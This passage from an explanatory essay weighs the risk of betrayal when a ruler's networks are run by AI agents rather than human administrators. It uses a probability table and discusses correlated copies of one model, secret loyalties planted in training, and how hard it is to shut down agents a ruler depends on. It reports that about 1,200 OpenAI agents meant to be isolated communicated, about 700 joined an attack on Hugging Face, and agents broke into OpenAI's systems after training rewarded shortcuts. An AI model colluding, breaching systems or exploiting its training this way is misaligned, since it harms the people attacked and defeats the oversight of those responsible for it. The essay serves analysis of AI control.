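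But a traitor among the remaining ten can reach much more. Suppose each human in the example has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, again independently of the others, and each of the old administrators ran a hundredth of the systems.

| Who controls the systems | Chance of a successful betrayal in a year | Share of systems affected | Average share lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
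| 100 administrators with separate systems | 63% | Usually 1% | 1% |
| Ten people who can each redirect all the agents | 10% | All | 10% |
| Two teams of five, with one approval needed from each | 0.2% | All | 0.2% |

Automation makes betrayal much rarer in the second arrangement, but the average loss is ten times as large. A ruler who depends on every system at once may care even more about the worst case, since losing all of them could end his rule, while losing one in a hundred is a nuisance. The third arrangement has a lower average loss than the human staff, so the benefit of automation depends on whether he divides control over the agents. The comparison also understates the risk from human staff, since nine of the 40 administrators in the hospital group could take over everything.

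Dividing control among the agents themselves is harder, because three copies of one model may all make the same mistake or respond to the same hidden instruction. If the copies always acted alike, a 1 percent risk of failure in one would still be a 1 percent risk for the group, no matter how many had to agree.

Agents can also influence one another, so the assumption that they act independently can be badly wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures cover only that attack, because METR did not examine the breach of OpenAI's own systems.

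### Who administers the AI administrator?

If an AI agent administers a ruler's network, control of the network also depends on whoever writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions, whoever runs the computers it works on, the company that trained the model, and whoever supplies the next version.

The ruler could ultimately depend on a person if he obtained a copy of the model and ran it on his own machines. The company could then no longer change it remotely, and the staff who install and instruct it would hold the old administrators' power. There would be fewer of them, perhaps only one. If that person locked the others out, the ruler would face the same problem as San Francisco, but with a larger network and no other staff who knew how to run it.

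If the ruler instead rents the model or takes every update, he would depend on the company's managers and employees, as Ukraine depended on the owner of Starlink, and perhaps on the government under which they work. Even a copy on his own machines could have acquired a secret loyalty during the company's training. Graves argues that AI companies have technical knowledge of their models that intelligence agencies lack. She proposes that each agency have a kind of counterintelligence officer who rechecks a model whenever its training, its job or the known threats change. That officer would need access to the agents and their records, and so would become another insider.

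Whether the chain could end in the model itself depends on what control means. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the agents to break into the company's computers. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar shortcuts, which may have made the behaviour more likely. The chain therefore leads back to people who built the training process but did not choose this result, and in that limited sense the decisions came from the models.

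Even so, the agents had little leverage over OpenAI, which did not need them to keep its services running. The company stopped their tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. A ruler who had dismissed his administrators might hesitate to shut down his agents. Pausing them all would also stop repairs, new accounts and updates until he found people who could do that work by hand. The longer this took, the more harm a suspect model would have to do before shutting it down was worthwhile.

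The ruler could shorten that time by keeping a second company's model ready and having a small human team practice the work regularly. The team would need full access in an emergency, and its members could refuse orders or leak information like any other administrators.
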